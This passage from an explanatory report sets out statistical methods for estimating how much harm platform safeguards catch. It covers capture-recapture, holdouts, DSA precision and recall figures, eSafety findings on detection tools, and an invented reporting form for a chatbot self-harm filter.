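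Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, but YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that reviewers check the videos from a sample of views and the rate excludes spam. Like Facebook's prevalence, the rate depends on the company's rules. It rose slightly after YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

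To estimate coverage from either company's figure, an evaluator has to add the views that removed posts would have received. The evaluator can estimate those views only roughly, from similar posts that stayed up.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

An evaluator who can't take a random sample may still have two separate lists of harmful cases. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a filter flags 400 harmful cases, users report 300, and 60 are on both lists. The filter caught 60 of the 300 reported cases, or 20 percent. If it also caught 20 percent of the cases that nobody reported, then its 400 cases are 20 percent of the total:

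total = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

Together, the two lists contain 640 different cases, so about 1,360 are on neither. Allowing for chance, the filter's coverage is between about 16 and 25 percent.

Coverage here is the share of reported cases that the filter flagged, so mistakes in the reports matter most. If 60 of the 300 reports concerned harmless messages that the filter rightly ignored, 240 valid reports would remain. The filter flagged 60 of those, so coverage would be 25 percent rather than 20 percent.

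The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to flag reported and unreported cases. In practice, both software and users recognise explicit threats more easily than veiled ones. The next table uses the same totals for the two lists, but the cases differ in how obvious they are.

| | All cases | Filter flags | Users report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 280 | 200 | 56 |
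| Subtle | 3,000 | 120 | 100 | 4 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

An evaluator who saw only the bottom row, without the first column, would again estimate 2,000 cases and 20 percent coverage. But there are 4,000 cases, and the filter catches 10 percent of them. Coverage looks too high when the lists share the same easy cases. Estimating obvious and subtle cases separately would give the right totals here, but the subtle total would depend on the four subtle cases that appear on both lists. If chance had put two there instead, the estimate would have been 6,000 subtle cases, and if it had put eight there, 1,500.

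Coverage can also look too low. If a filter deletes messages before anyone reads them, users can't report them, so few cases will appear in both the filter's records and user reports. The company could let the filter record its decisions for a while without acting on them, but it wouldn't protect users during that time.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy compares platforms' counts of removals and appeals to official crime statistics, which leave out unreported crimes. Criminologists estimate those crimes by surveying victims. Davy argues that platforms have an easier task because they can observe everything that happens on them and sample it. This holds for public posts, but much less for encrypted messages or harm that continues off the platform.

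Figures from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, suggest how much harm complaint counts can miss. eSafety received just over 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. In an earlier survey of nearly 2,000 people aged 16 to 18, 11.3 percent said they had been victims, which implies about 100,000 victims among the nearly one million Australians of those ages. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reporting rate, because the complaints cover six months and all ages, while the survey covers a teenager's whole life so far. Still, it seems clear that most victims never complain to the regulator.

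### Kinds of harm that nobody has recorded

Evaluators can also use a list of incidents to roughly estimate how often new types of harm will appear. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 500 incidents include 40 types seen exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of an unseen type is about 40/500, or 8 percent.

An evaluator can see why by taking each incident off the list in turn and checking whether its type occurs among the other 499. For 40 incidents, or 8 percent, it doesn't, so their types would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next incident should have about the same chance of being a new type. A company whose specification covers every type on the list should therefore expect about 8 percent of future incidents to fall outside it.

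The estimate doesn't show how severe the unseen types are, and it depends on how finely the evaluator divides incidents into types. If the evaluator merged the 40 types into five broader ones with eight incidents each, no type would occur only once and the estimate would be zero. Duplicate reports also lower the estimate, because the evaluator may count one incident as two of the same type when two newspapers describe it differently.

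Reporting bias is a more serious problem, because the estimate applies to the next recorded incident, not the next one that happens. Suppose half of all incidents are private harms of types that never reach the list, such as a slowly growing dependency on a chatbot. The chance that the next incident, recorded or not, is of an unlisted type is then half of 8 percent plus half of 100 percent, or 54 percent.

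### Holdouts

A randomised holdout measures how much harm a safeguard removes without counting what the safeguard catches. The company withholds the safeguard from a random group of users and later compares their experiences with everyone else's. The comparison has to include harms outside the specification, as Instagram's 2021 survey did. The result then accounts for displacement, such as when fraudsters lose their fake shops and cheat the same users through private messages instead.

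Suppose 5 percent of people in the holdout and 4.5 percent of those with the safeguard are harmed in a month, so the safeguard removes a tenth of the harm. If 10,000 people in each group answered a survey, the margin of error on the half-point difference would be about 0.6 points, so the safeguard might have done nothing. With 100,000 in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.2 points, which would put the reduction in harm between 6 and 14 percent.

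Labelling what each group sees is expensive too. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), also from Pinterest, proposes a cheaper method. The company carefully labels a sample of content once to estimate how often content with a given risk score is harmful. It can then estimate prevalence in any group from the risk scores of the content that group viewed. These estimates could be wrong if the safeguard changes how scores relate to harm. For example, if offenders reword their posts to get lower scores, measured harm will fall more than actual harm.

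A holdout can also mislead when the safeguard affects people who don't have it. Suppose that, without a filter, 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000 users would lose money to fraud. Giving one group the filter prevents 20 of its frauds, but the fraudsters find 10 more victims in the holdout. The filter then appears to halve fraud, with 30 victims against 60, although the total has fallen only from 100 to 90. If the company instead bans every fraudster the filter catches, the bans also protect the holdout, and the filter looks less useful than it is. Evaluators can reduce both problems by randomising whole regions or schools instead of individuals, but this requires a much larger experiment.

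The ethical objection to a holdout is that it exposes people to harm the company might have prevented. In the survey example, withholding a working safeguard from 100,000 people for a month would leave about 500 more of them harmed. But a company that never tests may rely for years on a safeguard that does nothing, which exposes everyone. A holdout seems easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard works, the harm is fairly minor, and the test is short. If a company can't launch a feature everywhere at once, it can choose at random who gets it first, which needn't delay the launch overall.

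Switching off hash matching for a random group of users would be wrong. It almost certainly finds known abuse images, and much of the harm from the experiment would fall on the children in the pictures, who never agreed to it. For a harm as rare as a pandemic, the company would probably learn nothing from such an experiment, since neither group is likely to cause one while it runs.

### Accuracy figures under the EU's rules

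The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025. For automated moderation, companies must report accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct), precision and recall. The instructions require these figures "for automatically removed content" but provide no formula. Companies can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because it also depends on the violations the software left up.

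Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported. If a platform's accuracy A, precision P and recall R all describe the same set of decisions, they also imply what share of the items in that set broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − 2R + R ÷ P)

The last column of the table applies this formula.

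| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
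| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |

YouTube's figures show that accuracy is a poor measure of coverage when violations are rare. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would catch 16 of these and wrongly flag about three harmless items. It would be 98.92 percent accurate, the same as software that never flagged anything.

TikTok probably tested its software on content that somebody had already flagged as suspicious, since 96 percent of all TikTok videos are unlikely to break the rules. A recall figure from such a test leaves out violations that nobody noticed. YouTube may have included more of these violations in its much lower figure, or it may have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without human help. The figures therefore don't show that TikTok's software is 600 times better at finding violations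 than YouTube's.

Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same decisions. With 94 percent precision and 95 percent recall, at most about 11 percent of decisions could be wrong, but an accuracy of 84 percent means 16 percent were. The figures may be averages over several systems. If other platforms also averaged theirs, the last column isn't reliable for them either.

Davy called the accuracy information that platforms had supplied under the law "essentially meaningless". The common template is an improvement because it includes recall, but companies can still choose very different denominators for it. Averages can also hide a filter that barely works in some languages. Only Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

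Even the counts of platforms' moderation decisions are uncertain, although the European Commission says the new format makes them easy to compare. Trujillo and colleagues compared YouTube's report with the EU's public database, where the numbers should in principle match. For actions that YouTube took on its own initiative under its own rules, excluding adverts, they found about 30 million in the report but only 170,000 in the database.

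### Where companies use detection tools

Australia's eSafety asks companies which tools they use on which services. In July 2024 it ordered Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years on child sexual abuse and sexual extortion. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, which covers the first round, found that Apple, Discord, Google and Microsoft did not use hash matching on every part of their services.

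eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* covers January to June 2025. The table gives its findings for four of the companies.

| Company | Tools for new abuse images | Language analysis for sexual extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | None | None |
| Google | On YouTube, Gemini and suspicious Drive accounts; not on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages | On YouTube; not on Chat, Meet or Messages |
| Microsoft | On Xbox; not on OneDrive, Outlook or Teams | On Xbox; not on Teams |
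| Snap | On some parts of Snapchat; in Chats and Private Stories only after a report | On some parts of Snapchat; in Chats only after a report |

These answers are useful evidence about scope and reach. Microsoft used to check Outlook attachments against known abuse images only when the email was sent from North America. It now checks them worldwide, which increases reach even if the matching software is no better. A few answers also concern the response. The time that abuse material stayed available on Snapchat fell from 3 hours 21 minutes to 18 minutes, so fewer people would have seen it.

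Video calls remain a large gap. In the first half of 2025, only Skype looked for live abuse in them. Skype began checking calls by high-risk users in certain regions in February, then shut down in May. The third report was published on 14 July 2026 and covers the second half of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published 3rd transparency report on child sexual exploitation*. eSafety found that by then Microsoft was the only company using tools to detect live abuse in video calls.

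A list of tools doesn't show how much harm they catch or where it happens. If 80 percent of the sexual extortion on an app took place in private chats, perfect tools everywhere else would catch at most 20 percent of it. The EU's figures give a recall for the platform's automated systems but don't break down where the harm occurs.

eSafety has put similar questions to chatbot companies. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers four of them, which received notices in October 2025. None had robust age checks. Character.AI has since introduced age checks in Australia and removed the chat function for under-18s, and Chub AI has withdrawn from the country, eSafety reported in 2026. The timing suggests that having to answer the questions prompted some of these changes.

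### A reporting form

An evaluator could put all these estimates on one form. The example below is for a chatbot filter that responds to signs of self-harm. The filter and the figures are invented.

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Specification | Detect any single English message, typed or spoken, in which a user asks for a method of self-harm or states an intention to self-harm. Withhold instructions and show crisis support. |
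| Exclusions | Other languages; hints spread over several messages; dependency on the chatbot |
| Precision | 60% (56–64%), from 600 flagged conversations |
| Scope share | 0.30 (0.20–0.40) |
| Reach | 0.80 (0.75–0.85); the filter does not yet run in voice mode |
| Detection rate | 0.90 (0.85–0.93); it caught 180 of the 200 in-scope cases that reviewers found where it runs |
| Coverage | 22% (13–32%) |
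| Source of the total | A random sample of conversations, which clinicians labelled for any harm involving self-harm or dependency, whether or not the filter covers it. Omits harm that the conversations don't show. |
| Severity weights | All harmful conversations count equally. If one with an immediate plan for self-harm counts as 20 others, coverage is 41%. |
| Harm averted and displacement | Not yet measured; the company plans a randomised rollout in voice mode |

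A precision of 60 percent would be unacceptable for a filter that reported users to the police, but here a false alarm usually just shows somebody a crisis line number they don't need.

The low end of the range for coverage is the product of the three lowest values, and the high end is the product of the three highest. Most of the range's width is due to the scope share, which is uncertain because the clinicians disagreed about what counts as dependency. A clearer definition of dependency would narrow the range much more than further tests of the filter would.

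For the severity entry, suppose that out of 1,000 harmful conversations, 60 of the 300 in scope and 20 of the 700 outside it involve an immediate plan. If each of these 80 conversations counts as much as 20 of the others, the in-scope conversations make up 1,440 of a total weight of 2,520, and the scope share rises from 30 to 57 percent. With the same reach and detection rate, coverage is 41 percent. The company should publish both the weighted and unweighted results, since readers may disagree about the weights.

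A company could still choose a convenient definition of harm, so it must state the source of the total on the form. An outside reviewer could then label the same sample using a different definition. If the company has no estimate of the scope share, it should write "unknown" rather than omit the row. In that case, with a reach of 0.80 and a detection rate of 0.90, coverage could be anywhere from 0 to 72 percent.
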